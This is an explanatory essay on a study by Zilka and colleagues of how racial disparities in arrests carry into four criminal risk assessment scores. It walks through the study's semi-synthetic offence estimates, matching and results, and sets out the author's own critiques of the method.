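# Miri Zilka and colleagues on how unequal arrest rates carry into criminal risk scores

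## Why arrest records are an uneven measure of crime

Courts, prisons and probation services use risk assessment instruments to estimate how likely a person is to be rearrested, be reconvicted or miss a court date. Most of these instruments use the person's criminal record, which includes only offences that police learned of and acted on. Police do not catch every group equally often for the same conduct. In *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023) examined how far this disparity carries over into risk scores. On four instruments, they found that Black people scored 0.5 to 2.8 percentage points higher than White people with similar arrest records. The gap grew to between 4.5 and 11 points when the comparison included an estimate of the offences that led to no arrest.

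Miri Zilka, the first author, works on machine learning at the University of Cambridge. The university's profile *Miri Zilka* lists February 2026 as the start of Zilka's assistant professorship. Zilka earned a doctorate at Warwick on the physics side of analytical science, then turned to algorithms in criminal justice and social care, where the people affected cannot opt out. The 2023 study builds partly on two papers from 2022, a survey of public US criminal justice datasets and a study of how unevenly US police enforce marijuana laws.

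### From offence to sentence

Zilka and colleagues describe law enforcement as a funnel that starts with every offence and narrows to those that end in prison. Police learn of an offence when a victim or third party reports it, or when officers discover it themselves, as they usually do with drunk driving and drug possession. Differences between groups can start at this stage, because witnesses may report some people more readily than others, and police will find more possession cases in a neighbourhood they patrol more, even if possession is equally common elsewhere.

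An officer who discovers an offence can arrest the person, issue a fine or citation, or give an informal warning, which is usually not recorded. Some reports also lead to no arrest because police do not record them as crimes or do not investigate them. Differential enforcement refers to differences between groups in how often the same offence is reported, discovered or followed by arrest.

After an arrest, officials decide whether to charge the suspect. A court then decides whether to release the suspect outright, set conditions, set bail or order detention before trial. The court later reaches a verdict and, if it convicts, imposes a sentence. Minimum sentences can depend on earlier convictions, so differences in who is arrested at twenty can lead to longer sentences at thirty for those who were arrested.

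Small differences in how often police discover offences and make arrests compound. Suppose that two groups each commit 1,000 possession offences (the figures are invented). Police discover 40 in the first group and 80 in the second. They make arrests in half of the first group's cases and three quarters of the second's, or 20 arrests against 60. Courts convict half of those arrested in each group. The second group then has 30 convictions and the first has 10, although both committed the same number of offences.

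### What the instruments do

Most US states have courts that use risk assessment instruments before trial and at sentencing. These instruments usually predict whether a person will miss a court date, be arrested again within a fixed period, or be arrested again for a violent offence. Prisons also use such scores to judge how dangerous inmates are to one another and to staff, and parole boards and probation services use them too. In England and Wales, the scores inform pre-sentence reports to the court, the choice of rehabilitation programmes and the allocation of cases to staff, but are never the only ground for a decision, according to *Risk of Serious Violence of those already known to the Probation Service* (Setchi, Madgwick and colleagues, 2025).

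Research going back to the 1950s suggests that statistical predictions are more accurate than those of experts with the same information, which is a reasonable argument for using risk scores. It is less clear whether the scores change what judges do. Zilka and colleagues cite work by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, who found no change in incarceration or crime rates, and no sign of change in racial disparities in sentencing, after judges in Virginia adopted a risk assessment tool. Nobody knows how closely those judges followed the scores, so a gap in scores between groups does not necessarily lead to a gap in their sentences.

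The study covers four instruments with public scoring rules. Most commercial products, including COMPAS, have secret rules, so outsiders cannot recompute their scores. Two of the instruments are part of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which the philanthropy Arnold Ventures developed for pretrial decisions. The New Criminal Arrest score (NCA) estimates the chance of any new arrest during pretrial release, and the New Violent Criminal Arrest score (NVCA) estimates the chance of an arrest for violence. Courts receive the NVCA only as a yes-or-no flag, but the study used the underlying six-point scale.

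The third, the Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument (VPRAI), gives a single score covering both missed court dates and new arrests. Zilka and colleagues could not compute three of its inputs (outstanding warrants, length of residence, and work or childcare), and they substituted drug convictions for a history of drug abuse. Their version therefore depends more on enforcement than the real VPRAI does.

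The fourth, version 3 of the British Offender Group Reconviction Scale (OGRS3), estimates the chance of a further proven offence, largely from age and criminal history. Zilka and colleagues write that none of the four instruments takes race, ethnicity or gender as an input. For OGRS3, this looks doubtful on gender, because the *Risk of Serious Harm Guidance 2020* (2020) from HMPPS, the prison and probation service of England and Wales, lists legal gender among the inputs to the service's current predictors. This makes little difference here, since the study compares people of the same sex.

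All four instruments, or close successors, remain in use in 2026. APPR, which trains courts to use the PSA, reports in *About the Public Safety Assessment* that Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah have adopted it statewide, and that many counties and cities have adopted it too. Most of Virginia's agencies still use a revised VPRAI, but the Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services expects the PSA to replace it statewide by the end of 2028 (*Report on Pretrial Services Agencies*, 2025). McClory-Tiarks, Paterson-Young and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence in Probation* that OGRS is now called the All Reoffending Predictor. HMPPS revised its guidance in March 2026 to match updated predictors, so the formula from OGRS's third version may no longer be in use.

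Virginia's switch to the PSA will make its risk scores depend more heavily on people's records than before. The original VPRAI includes questions about residence and work, which require an interview. The PSA needs no interview because it uses only age, the current charge and the person's record. The Virginia General Assembly has since made the interview optional and the risk assessment compulsory (*Chapter 526*, 2026).

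### Scoring one person

The NCA is simple enough to work out by hand. Zilka and colleagues set out its seven inputs as follows.

| Input | Points |
|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger at the current arrest | 2 |
| Another charge pending at the time of the arrest | 3 |
| Prior misdemeanour conviction | 1 |
| Prior felony conviction | 1 |
| Prior violent convictions | 1 for one or two, 2 for three or more |
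| Failures to appear in court in the past two years | 1 for one, 2 for two or more |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | 2 |

The total runs from 0 to 13, and a second step converts it to a score from 1 to 6. A total of 0 becomes a score of 1, 1 or 2 becomes 2, 3 or 4 becomes 3, 5 or 6 becomes 4, 7 or 8 becomes 5, and 9 to 13 becomes 6.

If police arrest a 35-year-old man who was once convicted of a misdemeanour (an offence less serious than a felony) and fined, and nothing else on the list applies to him, he has 1 point and a score of 2. Without that conviction, he would have no points and a score of 1. The scale spans five steps, so the one conviction moves him by a fifth of its range.

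If the officer had let him off with a warning for the earlier offence, he would score 1 today. If the judge had sent him to jail for a week instead of fining him, he would have 2 further points and a score of 3. The same conduct leads to three different scores, depending on what an officer and a judge decided years ago. A second conviction for a non-violent misdemeanour would add nothing by itself, because the input only records whether he has any. For minor offending, then, uneven enforcement affects the score mainly through the first conviction.

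### Arrests, charges and convictions

The NCA score depends on decisions by prosecutors and courts as well as on arrests, although the study's language encourages readers to see the problem as one of arrest data. Three of the score's seven inputs are convictions, and a fourth, a sentence to incarceration, requires a conviction. The pending charge, which carries the most points, requires an open case but no verdict. Age is the only input that doesn't depend on earlier decisions by police, prosecutors or courts.

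Zilka and colleagues took their records from a court office, the District Clerk's Office of Harris County, Texas, so what they call an arrest is a charge that reached the court. The data omit arrests that prosecutors dropped before that point, and the recorded outcomes reflect plea bargains, verdicts and sentences as well as policing.

Zilka and colleagues think this may make their results conservative, since racial disparities probably affect the step from arrest to conviction too. That is plausible but not certain. If officers arrest Black suspects on weaker evidence and prosecutors then drop more of those cases, charges will be less uneven than arrests were. Either way, the study measures the combined effect of policing and some of what follows it, so its results don't show that police officers cause the whole gap.

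### Why a test on re-arrest can hide the problem

To find out whether an instrument works, an evaluator compares its scores with what people went on to do. Nobody can observe all of what they went on to do. American evaluators therefore use re-arrest, and British ones reconviction. HMPPS is admirably exact about this: its guidance defines the risk of reconviction as the probability that someone will "further offend and be brought to justice". That is a product of two quantities. For a single further offence, and with arrest in place of conviction:

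P(re-arrest) = P(re-offence) × P(arrest given re-offence)

If the members of two groups each have a 40% chance of offending again, but police arrest one in four reoffenders in the first group and one in two in the second, the re-arrest rates are 10% and 20%. An instrument that predicts those rates is exactly right about re-arrest, but it is useless for comparing the groups' risk of reoffending, which is the same.

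An instrument can produce such figures without using a person's race. Heavier enforcement in the past adds convictions to a person's record, which raise the score. Heavier enforcement after release then produces re-arrests that seem to confirm the score. Because the instrument and its test share the same error, the test cannot detect it. This is label bias, the error that arises when a model is trained or tested on a proxy that differs systematically from the real outcome.

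A larger sample of arrest records gives a more precise estimate of the re-arrest rate, but it contains no information about offences that nobody discovered. The developers of the PSA worked from about 750,000 cases and checked the result on more than 500,000 others, and APPR reports that the tool predicts well across all racial and ethnic groups. This may well be true of re-arrest. The British evidence has the same limit at a later stage, conviction. Craik, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Revalidation*, found OGRS3 well calibrated, meaning that its predicted rates agreed closely with actual rates of conviction.

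The PSA's New Criminal Arrest score is fairly named, since APPR's *How the PSA Works* openly defines the outcome as an arrest, whether in custody or by citation or summons. But judges do not set release conditions to prevent arrests. APPR describes the score as an estimate of whether people will stay "arrest-free", but says the local table that turns scores into release conditions is there to improve "law-abiding behavior". The score suits that second purpose only if the arrest rate is the same for everyone.

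An auditor who never looks at re-arrest can make a similar mistake. Suppose the auditor compares a Black man and a White man with two arrests each and finds that their scores are equal. If police make an arrest for one in two of the Black man's offences and one in four of the White man's, two arrests stand for about four offences by the Black man and eight by the White man. The equal scores look fair only because the auditor has paired two people whose conduct was quite different. Zilka and colleagues set out to correct this version of the problem.

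The argument holds only if arrest rates differ for the same conduct, and re-arrest figures cannot show whether they do. If police arrested one in four offenders in both groups, but 40% of the first group offended and 80% of the second, the re-arrest rates would also be 10% and 20%, and the second group's higher scores would be justified.

### What earlier work had shown

Much of this was already known from research on predictive policing, in which police use software to forecast where crime will occur and send patrols there. If the forecasts are based on recorded crime, patrols go where police have already recorded the most. They find more crime there, and the new records raise the next forecast for the same places. Zilka and colleagues credit Kristian Lum and William Isaac (2016), Danielle Ensign and colleagues (2018) and Nil-Jana Akpinar and colleagues (2021) with showing how uneven discovery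 and reporting can produce such loops and unequal outcomes. Risk scores use the records that patrols create, although they don't direct patrols themselves, and Zilka and colleagues worry that predictive policing could make the scores even less reliable.

Laurel Eckhouse and colleagues (2019) and Sharad Goel and colleagues (2021) had already explored the problem for risk scores in theory. Theory can establish that testing a score against re-arrests may hide a bias, but not whether the bias is large enough to matter in a courtroom. Zilka and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, they are the first to try to measure how large it is. To do this, they needed a count of offences that did not come from arrest records, so they built one from two national surveys.

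## Estimating the offences that did not lead to arrest

Zilka and colleagues use the two national surveys to estimate how many offences each group commits per arrest. This is enough to compare groups, although nobody can look up the offences for which a particular person was never arrested. They then assign the missing offences to people in the court records by weighted random draw. This gives each person a semi-synthetic record, which combines real arrests with simulated unobserved offences.

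### Court records and two surveys

The real arrests come from the Neulaw database, which holds 3.1 million court records from Harris County, the Texas county that includes Houston. The records run from 1977 to April 2012, but the study uses only those from 1992 onwards because the earlier years have gaps. Each defendant has a unique identifier, so a researcher can link one person's cases over two decades. Zilka and colleagues know of only one other public source that allows this, a COMPAS dataset, and they consider it unethical to use because it contains people's full names. The Harris County histories are also incomplete because they leave out juvenile cases and cases from other counties, so a man with five arrests in Dallas and one in Houston appears to be a first-time offender.

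For drug use, drug selling and driving under the influence, Zilka and colleagues used the National Survey on Drug Use and Health (NSDUH), in which Americans answer questions about their own conduct. They estimated how often police had arrested respondents who admitted to an offence in the past year.

The result appears to be a share of people, but the method requires a share of offences. Someone who smokes marijuana every weekend commits about fifty offences a year. If one leads to an arrest, the arrest rate is 2% per offence but 100% per user. A drug-use "offence" in the semi-synthetic records is therefore closer to a year of drug use than to a single act. This has little effect on the comparison between groups if their users take drugs about equally often. If one group's users take drugs more often, some of what looks like heavier enforcement against that group is due to their more frequent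 use.

The survey also misses many of the people police arrest most. *National Survey on Drug Use and Health (NSDUH)*, the federal agency SAMHSA's guide to the data, lists the excluded groups as active-duty military, residents of institutions such as prisons, and homeless people outside shelters. Together they make up less than 2% of the population, but leaving them out is a more serious problem for estimating arrests than for estimating drug use. If Black drug users are more likely than White ones to be in prison, the survey misses more Black users with arrests, and the study understates the difference in arrest rates.

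SAMHSA also warns that figures from before and after the method changes of 1999 and 2002 can't be compared, and that the same is true of some series after a redesign in 2015. Zilka and colleagues still combine the years 1992 to 2019, because single years contain too few people in some subgroups. Their main results use one average rate per subgroup. As a check, they fitted a straight line through the yearly rates, which made little difference. Combining the years would distort the comparison between groups only if the changes affected Black and White respondents differently, and the study does not examine whether they did.

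For property offences, assault, robbery and sex offences, the study uses victims' reports from the National Crime Victimization Survey (NCVS) for 1992 to 2020. Interviewers question everyone aged 12 or over in the sampled households about crimes in the previous six months, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *National Crime Victimization Survey (NCVS) Series*. The datasheet *National Crime Victimization Survey (NCVS)* gives the sample as about 49,000 households and notes that victims report whether police learned of the crime and made an arrest. The arrest rate for these crimes is therefore a share of offences, including some that nobody reported to the police. Victims don't tell interviewers about every crime either, so Zilka and colleagues expect their estimates of unobserved offences to be too low.

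The survey records what victims noticed about offenders. *Race and Ethnicity of Violent Crime Offenders and Arrestees, 2018* (Beck, 2021) reports that victims could give the offender's race or ethnicity in 86% of violent incidents that year. Victims of property crime often never see the thief, and Zilka and colleagues count only property offences where the victim could describe the offender. In the Bureau of Justice Statistics' 2018 questionnaire, victims who learned about the offender only afterwards, for example from the police, skip the questions on age, sex and race. Interviewers also leave out merchandise stolen from shops. The study's arrest rate for property crime therefore comes mainly from thefts that someone saw, while the court records presumably include plenty of shoplifting. Police probably solve a larger share of witnessed thefts, which is another reason to think the study counts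 too few unobserved offences.

Neither survey provided arrest rates for Harris County. SAMHSA removes geographic variables from the public files to protect respondents' privacy. Zilka and colleagues therefore divide the county's arrests by national arrest rates. If police in the county are twice as likely as police elsewhere to make an arrest for drug possession, the method will estimate twice as many possession offences as there were. An error of the same proportion in both groups would not change the ratio between them. But Zilka and colleagues cite evidence that disparities in arrest rates vary significantly from place to place, particularly for drug offences.

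### From arrests to offences

The study sorts people into groups by age, sex and race, and treats each type of offence separately. For one group and one type of offence, the total number of offences N is the number of arrests A divided by the arrest rate AR:

N = A / AR

In an invented example, two groups of 50 people have 100 arrests per group for the same offence. Police make an arrest for 10% of the offences in the first group and 5% of those in the second, so the first group committed 1,000 offences and the second 2,000. A twofold difference in arrest rates is plausible. In an earlier version of the study, *Differential Enforcement and the Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, Zilka, Ashurst and colleagues (2022) estimated that police arrest Black men over 30 about 2.5 times as often as White men of that age for drug offences and driving under the influence.

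Dividing by a small arrest rate magnifies any error in that rate. If the true rate in the group with the 5% estimate were 4%, the group would have committed 2,500 offences instead of 2,000. A survey error of one percentage point would therefore leave out 500 offences, five times the group's number of arrests.

The next step is to subtract the offences that did lead to arrest. Since the court records cover only people with an arrest, the study also has to allow for offences by everyone else. It does this with λ (lambda), the share of a group's offences that it assigns to people who already have an arrest record. The number of unobserved offences U is then:

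U = λN − A

The main results use λ = 1. The 10% group then has 900 unobserved offences, or 18 per person, and the 5% group has 1,900, or 38 per person. If λ were 0.5, the 10% group would have 400, or 8 per person, and the 5% group would have 900, or 18 per person. λ can't be lower than the arrest rate, because U would then be negative.

### Sharing the offences out

Each unobserved offence goes to someone in the group by a random draw, and the same person can be drawn many times. Person i's chance in each draw is proportional to

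U/|g| + ωA_i

where |g| is the number of people in the group and A_i is the person's own number of arrests for that type of offence. The first term is the same for everyone in the group. The second depends on ω (omega), which sets how strongly a person's past arrests raise the chance of receiving unobserved offences.

Added up over the whole group, these weights come to U + ωA, so person i can expect to receive

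U × (U/|g| + ωA_i) / (U + ωA)

unobserved offences. In the 10% group with ω = 1, a person with four arrests has a weight of 18 + 4 = 22 out of 1,000 and can expect 900 × 22/1,000 = 19.8. A person with no arrests for this offence, who is in the records because of some other offence, has a weight of 18 and can expect 16.2. Raising ω to 10 changes the weights to 58 and 18 out of 1,900, and the expected numbers to about 27.5 and 8.5.

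| Expected unobserved offences | ω = 1 | ω = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% group, four arrests | 19.8 | 27.5 |
| 10% group, no arrests | 16.2 | 8.5 |
| 5% group, four arrests | 39.9 | 51.1 |
| 5% group, no arrests | 36.1 | 24.9 |

With ω = 1, a person's expected number of unobserved offences depends almost entirely on their group. The draws are random, so in about a quarter of simulations the person in the 10% group with no arrests would have more unobserved offences than the person with four. With ω = 10, the expected number for the person with four arrests is more than three times that for the person with none. As ω grows further, the expected numbers become proportional to arrests, approaching 36 for the person with four and 0 for the person with none.

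A low ω fits a group in which most people offend about equally often and those arrested were unlucky, while a high ω fits one in which a few people commit most of the offences and also get most of the arrests. To find out which is closer to the truth, researchers would have to follow many adults for years and record both their offences and their arrests. NSDUH interviews each person only once, and Zilka and colleagues know of no suitable public data. They tried values of ω from 1 to 10, and their results for Black and White people changed little.

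The choice of ω still affects which people the study treats as alike. With ω = 1, a person in the 5% group with no arrests has an expected total of 36.1 offences. A person in the 10% group would need ten or eleven arrests to reach the same total of arrests and unobserved offences. With ω = 10, about three arrests would be enough. The study reduces this effect by matching people on ranges of offence counts rather than exact totals.

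The range from 1 to 10 is also narrower than it looks. In the 2022 version, Zilka and colleagues used the weight 1 + ωA_i, which at ω = 1 gives the two people in the 10% group 30 and 6 unobserved offences, instead of 19.8 and 16.2. To match those 2022 results, ω in the 2023 rule would have to be 18 for the 10% group and 38 for the 5% group. They explain that they introduced U/|g| so that past arrests would count for less where unobserved offences are numerous, as with drug use.

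The 2022 rule can be defended. Suppose that rates of offending within a group follow a gamma distribution (a common model for counts that vary between people) and that every offence carries the same chance of arrest. A person's expected number of unobserved offences is then proportional to 1 + A_i/k, where k is larger when offending is spread more evenly across the group. This is the 2022 weight with ω = 1/k, and it does not depend on the arrest rate. On this model, using the 2023 rule with a single ω for both groups assumes that offending is spread more evenly in the 5% group than in the 10% group, and there is no evidence for that. For common offences, the values from 1 to 10 also leave out cases where a few people commit most of the offences.

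Old arrests should presumably count for less than recent ones. Zilka and colleagues give the example of a 40-year-old whose only arrest was at 18. They use a rolling time window, which is ten years long in the main results. For each year, the program uses only the arrests within the window to compute each person's chance of being assigned an unobserved offence, then distributes one year's share of those offences. If the 10% group's 900 offences cover ten years, the program distributes 90 a year. With ω = 1, the person with four arrests is assigned about 2.0 of those 90 on average while all four arrests are inside the window, and about 1.6 once they have all dropped out, the same as someone with no arrests.

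### What λ measures

Setting λ to 1 amounts to assuming that nobody in Harris County used drugs, drove drunk or stole without also turning up in the court records at some point between 1992 and 2012. This is obviously false, and Zilka and colleagues also ran the analysis with lower values, some fixed and some estimated. For drug offences and driving under the influence, they estimated λ from NSDUH with this formula:

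λ = (people with an arrest who report the offence in the past year) / (all people with an arrest)

The equation for U multiplies λ by all of the group's offences, so λ has to be the share of those offences that people with a record committed. The formula for λ instead gives the share of people with an arrest who have offended recently, and at one point the paper describes λ as a re-offence rate among people with a prior arrest. The closest estimate of that share of offences available from the survey is the formula's numerator divided by the number of people who report committing the offence.

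The two fractions can differ widely. Suppose 1,000 men have a past arrest, and 30 of them sold drugs last year, as did 30 men with no past arrest. The printed formula gives 30/1,000, or 3%. The share of sellers who have a past arrest is 30/60, or 50%.

Zilka and colleagues' reported values look much more like the second fraction, the share of offenders who have an arrest. For drug selling among men, they range from 0.38 to 0.54, and most are close to a half. It is much easier to believe that about half of the men who sell drugs have an arrest than that about half of all men with any past arrest sold drugs in the previous year, as the printed formula implies. The values for drug use also rise with age in all six combinations of race and sex. Older drug users have had more time to be arrested, so the second fraction would rise with age, whereas people with an arrest are unlikely to use more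 drugs as they get older. Zilka and colleagues explain the higher values for Black people as an indirect result of higher arrest rates, which also fits a share of offenders.

The error is most likely in the printed formula and not in the calculation, although only the study's published code could settle this. Even the corrected fraction counts people instead of offences. If people with an arrest offend more often than people without one, they commit more than half of the offences, and the right value of λ lies between the estimates and 1.

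NCVS data come from interviews with victims, so they can't show how many offenders have a record. For the offences the survey covers, Zilka and colleagues used the court records to set λ to the proportion of people with two or more arrests. These values range from 0.23 for property offences among younger Hispanic women to 0.85 for robbery among older Black men. Because they are re-arrest rates, they are subject to the same distortion from unequal arrest rates that the study examines.

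Using the same λ for every group causes a different problem. If police arrest one group more often for the same conduct, more of that group's offenders will have a record, and its λ should be higher. Suppose λ is 0.6 for the 10% group and 0.5 for the 5% group. People with a record then committed 600 offences in the 10% group and 1,000 in the 5% group, or 12 and 20 per person. The ratio between the groups falls from 2 to about 1.7. Among people with a record, a single λ of 1 therefore tends to overstate how much more the less policed group has offended. Consistent with this, the gap between Black and White people's scores is slightly smaller when Zilka and colleagues use their estimated values of λ.

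## Comparing risk scores for people with similar offending

Zilka and colleagues compare the risk scores of people of different races twice, matching them first on arrest records and then on the semi-synthetic records. Matching on arrest records can pair people who have not offended equally often. If police arrest Black people more often for the same conduct, the second comparison should show a larger racial gap in scores.

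### How the matching works

Zilka and colleagues draw 10,000 adults at random from the Harris County records and compute all four scores for each. The scores depend only on the real records, and the simulated offences affect only whom the study treats as comparable.

Two people match if they have the same sex, belong to the same age group (18–29, or 30 and over) and fall in the same bin for the number of offences of each type. The bins are 0, 1, 2, 3–4, 5–6, 7–9, 10–19, 20–49, and 50 or more. For example, Black and White men under 30 with a single aggravated assault form one set. In each set, the program subtracts the average White score from the average Black score. The average effect is the weighted average of these differences over all the sets, given as a percentage of the instrument's score range.

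Suppose there are only two sets (the figures are invented). Black people score 0.2 of a point higher on the NCA in the first set, which has 60% of the weight, and 0.6 of a point higher in the second, which has 40%. The average effect is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.36 of a point, or 7.2% of the five-point range between the lowest score, 1, and the highest, 6.

The study distinguishes eight types of offence, so without bins few people with long records would have a match. But with bins, matched people are only roughly alike. A 20-year-old can match a 28-year-old, although the NCA gives 2 points for being 22 or younger. If the Black people in a set are younger on average, some of the gap in that set is due to age. Zilka and colleagues tried other bins for offences but kept the two age groups throughout. Their matching software, DAME-FLAME, can also ignore the less important variables when it finds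 no exact match, but they do not say whether they used this option.

### The gap between Black and White people

The table shows how much higher Black people score than matched White people, as a percentage of each score range.

| Instrument | Matched on arrests | Matched on semi-synthetic records | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCA | 1.11 | 7.12 | 6.01 |
| NVCA | 0.88 | 4.65 | 3.77 |
| OGRS3 | 0.54 | 4.47 | 3.93 |
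| VPRAI | 2.76 | 10.72 | 7.96 |

On the NCA, the gap grows from 0.06 of a point to 0.36. A gap of 0.36 would result if 36 in every 100 Black people scored one point higher than White people with similar offending and the other 64 scored the same. OGRS3 is a probability, so its gap is easier to interpret. A Black person's predicted chance of a further proven offence is about half a percentage point higher than a White person's when they are matched on arrests, and a little over four points higher when they are matched on semi-synthetic records. The upper figure of 11.0 in the paper's abstract is the VPRAI's 10.72, rounded up.

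Zilka and colleagues also give the increases as percentages of the original gaps, from 289% for the VPRAI to 727% for OGRS3. These figures are so large mainly because the original gaps are so small, and the OGRS3 figure has an error of plus or minus 515 points, so the increases in percentage points are a better guide. The errors on the gaps are all below half a point, but they are standard deviations over five runs with different random seeds and leave out the uncertainty in the survey arrest rates, which is probably much larger.

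There is still a gap in risk scores between people with similar arrest records because the instruments count convictions, pending charges and sentences, which the matching leaves out. Two people with two arrests each can therefore have quite different scores.

The VPRAI has the largest gap in both comparisons, which may be partly because of how Zilka and colleagues reconstructed it. Their version gives a point for any prior conviction and another if the conviction was for drugs, because they used drug convictions as a substitute for a history of drug abuse. A single conviction for drug possession therefore adds 2 points to a person's score, and scores in their sample ranged only from 0 to 5.

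They suggest that the NCA has a larger gap than the NVCA because it is more sensitive to drug offences and drunk driving, for which Black and White arrest rates differ widely. A drug conviction can still raise a person's violence score, because the NVCA gives a point for any prior conviction, violent or not.

The increase also varies by sex and age. The next table shows how many percentage points the Black–White gap grows by in each subgroup when people are matched on semi-synthetic records instead of arrests.

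| Subgroup | NCA | NVCA | OGRS3 | VPRAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, 18–29 | 8.27 | 3.12 | 3.00 | 4.97 |
| Men, 30+ | 7.09 | 4.17 | 4.33 | 9.11 |
| Women, 18–29 | 1.74 | 2.72 | 0.32 | 2.90 |
| Women, 30+ | 3.76 | 3.89 | 3.24 | 5.82 |

The increase is larger for men on every instrument, and Zilka and colleagues trace this to arrest rates, which generally differ more between Black and White men than between Black and White women. Little can be concluded from the figures for younger women, since on three of the four instruments the error is larger than the increase. Older people mostly show larger increases than younger ones, perhaps because they have had longer to accumulate arrests. The exception is the NCA among men, but the difference between the age groups is smaller than the error on the younger men's figure.

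### The result for Hispanic people

The gap between Hispanic and non-Hispanic White people does not rise comparably. When people are matched on semi-synthetic records instead of arrests, the gap goes from 0.75% to 0.94% of the score range on the NCA, from 0.30% to 0.28% on the NVCA, from 1.19% to 0.89% on OGRS3 and from 0.58% to 0.19% on the VPRAI. Hispanic people score higher in every case.

The last two figures depend on a correction to the published table, which appears to swap the OGRS3 and VPRAI headings in its Hispanic panel. As printed, the VPRAI gap fell by 0.30 to 0.89, which is impossible because it started at 0.58. The OGRS3 gap started at 1.19, and a fall of 0.30 from there does give 0.89. In the other column, subtracting the printed fall of 0.39 from 0.58 gives 0.19, so that column must be the VPRAI.

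This result is weak evidence that uneven enforcement leaves Hispanic people's scores unaffected. The drug survey suggests that police arrest Hispanic men more often than White men for drug offences and drunk driving. For property, violent and sex offences, the victim survey included too few Hispanic offenders to give a reliable arrest rate, so Zilka and colleagues used the White rate, which assumes that enforcement is equal for the two groups. They add that national rates may fit Hispanic people in Harris County poorly, because the county's Hispanic population is much larger than average.

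It is also uncertain which defendants in the court records are Hispanic. According to Criminal Justice Datasheets' *Neulaw datasheet*, the county does not identify Hispanic defendants, so the creators of the database estimated ethnicity from surnames. Court records generally identify Hispanic defendants poorly. In *Race and Ethnicity (Mis)measurement in the U.S. Criminal Justice System*, Finlay, Luh and Mueller-Smith (2024) linked criminal records to Census Bureau data, in which people mostly report their own ethnicity or that of a family member. Courts in the ten states they studied, including Texas, recorded only 15–16% of Hispanic defendants as Hispanic. The most common error was to record them as White.

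Surnames recover some of this information but also introduce errors. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, measured how such errors affect a gap between groups. They took 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had stated their race or ethnicity, then inferred it from each voter's name and place of residence. Of the people the method labelled Hispanic, 74% had described themselves as Hispanic and 15% as White. Including that many White people will make the group look more like the White group than it should.

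Xin and colleagues then compared average car insurance premiums for people of each voter's age and sex in the same ZIP code. When they used the ethnicity voters reported, Hispanic voters faced premiums $3.55 a month higher than White voters. Random labelling errors would have reduced this gap to $2.52. With inferred ethnicity, they measured a gap of $3.32, because the labelling errors varied with the racial make-up of the neighbourhood, as premiums did. For Black voters, using inferred ethnicity increased the measured gap from $2.66 to $3.42.

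The size of the error in the North Carolina study does not apply to Houston, because that study looked at insurance premiums rather than risk scores and the Harris County labels come from surnames without addresses. But errors in inferred ethnicity can make a gap look smaller or larger, and nobody can tell which happened here without self-reported ethnicity for the same defendants.

The main comparison, between Black and White people, may have a related problem because its White group may include many Hispanic people, in a county where they make up about 40% of the population. Zilka and colleagues describe the White group as non-Hispanic only where they compare it with Hispanic people.

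### Changing the assumptions

The Black–White gap persisted in every variation Zilka and colleagues report. They set λ, the share of offences assigned to people with a record, to 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 and 1, and also estimated it from the data. They set ω, the weight on past arrests, to 1, 3, 5 and 10. They tried time windows of 5, 10, 15 and 20 years, and merged the highest offence bins into "20 or more" and then "10 or more". The size of the gap depended more on the instrument than on λ or ω.

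The Hispanic–White gap was much less stable, except on OGRS3. The λ of 1 used in the main results happened to produce the smallest gaps, while the estimated values of λ generally produced the largest.

The stability of the Black–White gap across these tests is some evidence for it, but the tests are not fully independent. They all use the same two surveys and the same matching procedure, so an error in either would affect every test.

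Zilka and colleagues also asked what would happen if enforcement in some places were more uneven than the national surveys suggest. They multiplied the Black arrest rates by 2, 3 and 5 and ran the comparison again, with these Black–White gaps as a result:

| Black arrest rates | NCA | NVCA | OGRS3 | VPRAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 7.12 | 4.65 | 4.47 | 10.72 |
| Doubled | 8.48 | 6.13 | 4.95 | 11.27 |
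| Tripled | 11.12 | 7.65 | 6.59 | 14.33 |
| Multiplied by 5 | 14.20 | 9.70 | 8.62 | 18.22 |

Multiplying the rates by five roughly doubles the gap on most instruments. Zilka and colleagues call these results highly artificial and suggest that the gap may grow because fewer people can be matched. They did not try a smaller disparity, reasoning that "Lower disparity would not increase harm." That is true, but a run with equal arrest rates would have shown something more important, which is how much of the gap would remain if police treated both groups alike.

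### The missing run with equal arrest rates

If unequal enforcement explains the whole increase in the gap, the increase should vanish when arrest rates are equal, but there is reason to doubt that it would. Zilka and colleagues do not discuss the following argument, and its examples use invented figures.

In the 2022 version of the study, Zilka and colleagues compared people with the same NCA score and found that Black people had more arrests on average. In the 2023 version, they compared people with similar arrests and found that Black people had higher scores. Both findings can be true because when one group is higher on two measures that are only loosely related, and people are matched on either measure, that group will still be higher on the other.

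The same thing can happen with simulated offences. When ω is low, a person's simulated offences depend so little on their own arrests that two people with the same total can have quite different arrest records. If one group has more arrests per person before matching, its members will tend to have more arrests after matching too, and therefore higher scores.

Two hypothetical groups both have an arrest rate of 10%. In the low-arrest group, half the people have 1 arrest and half have 3, for an average of 2. In the high-arrest group, half have 2 and half have 4, for an average of 3. The method gives an average of 18 unobserved offences per person in the low-arrest group and 27 in the high-arrest group. With ω = 1, the expected totals, including arrests, are 18.1 for people with 1 arrest and 21.9 for people with 3 in the low-arrest group, and 28.1 for people with 2 arrests and 31.9 for people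 with 4 in the high-arrest group.

If the simulated offences follow a Poisson distribution (a standard model for random counts), more than half of each group falls in the bin for 20–49 offences. Within that bin, people from the low-arrest group average about 2.3 arrests and those from the high-arrest group about 3.0, so matching removes less than a third of the original difference. The remaining gap in scores would count in the study as an effect of enforcement, even though police arrested both groups at the same rate.

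With ω = 10, the difference within the bin falls to about 0.2 of an arrest. The gap stayed fairly stable as Zilka and colleagues raised ω from 1 to 10, which is good evidence that the matching didn't create most of it. If it had, the gap should have shrunk along with the difference within the bin.

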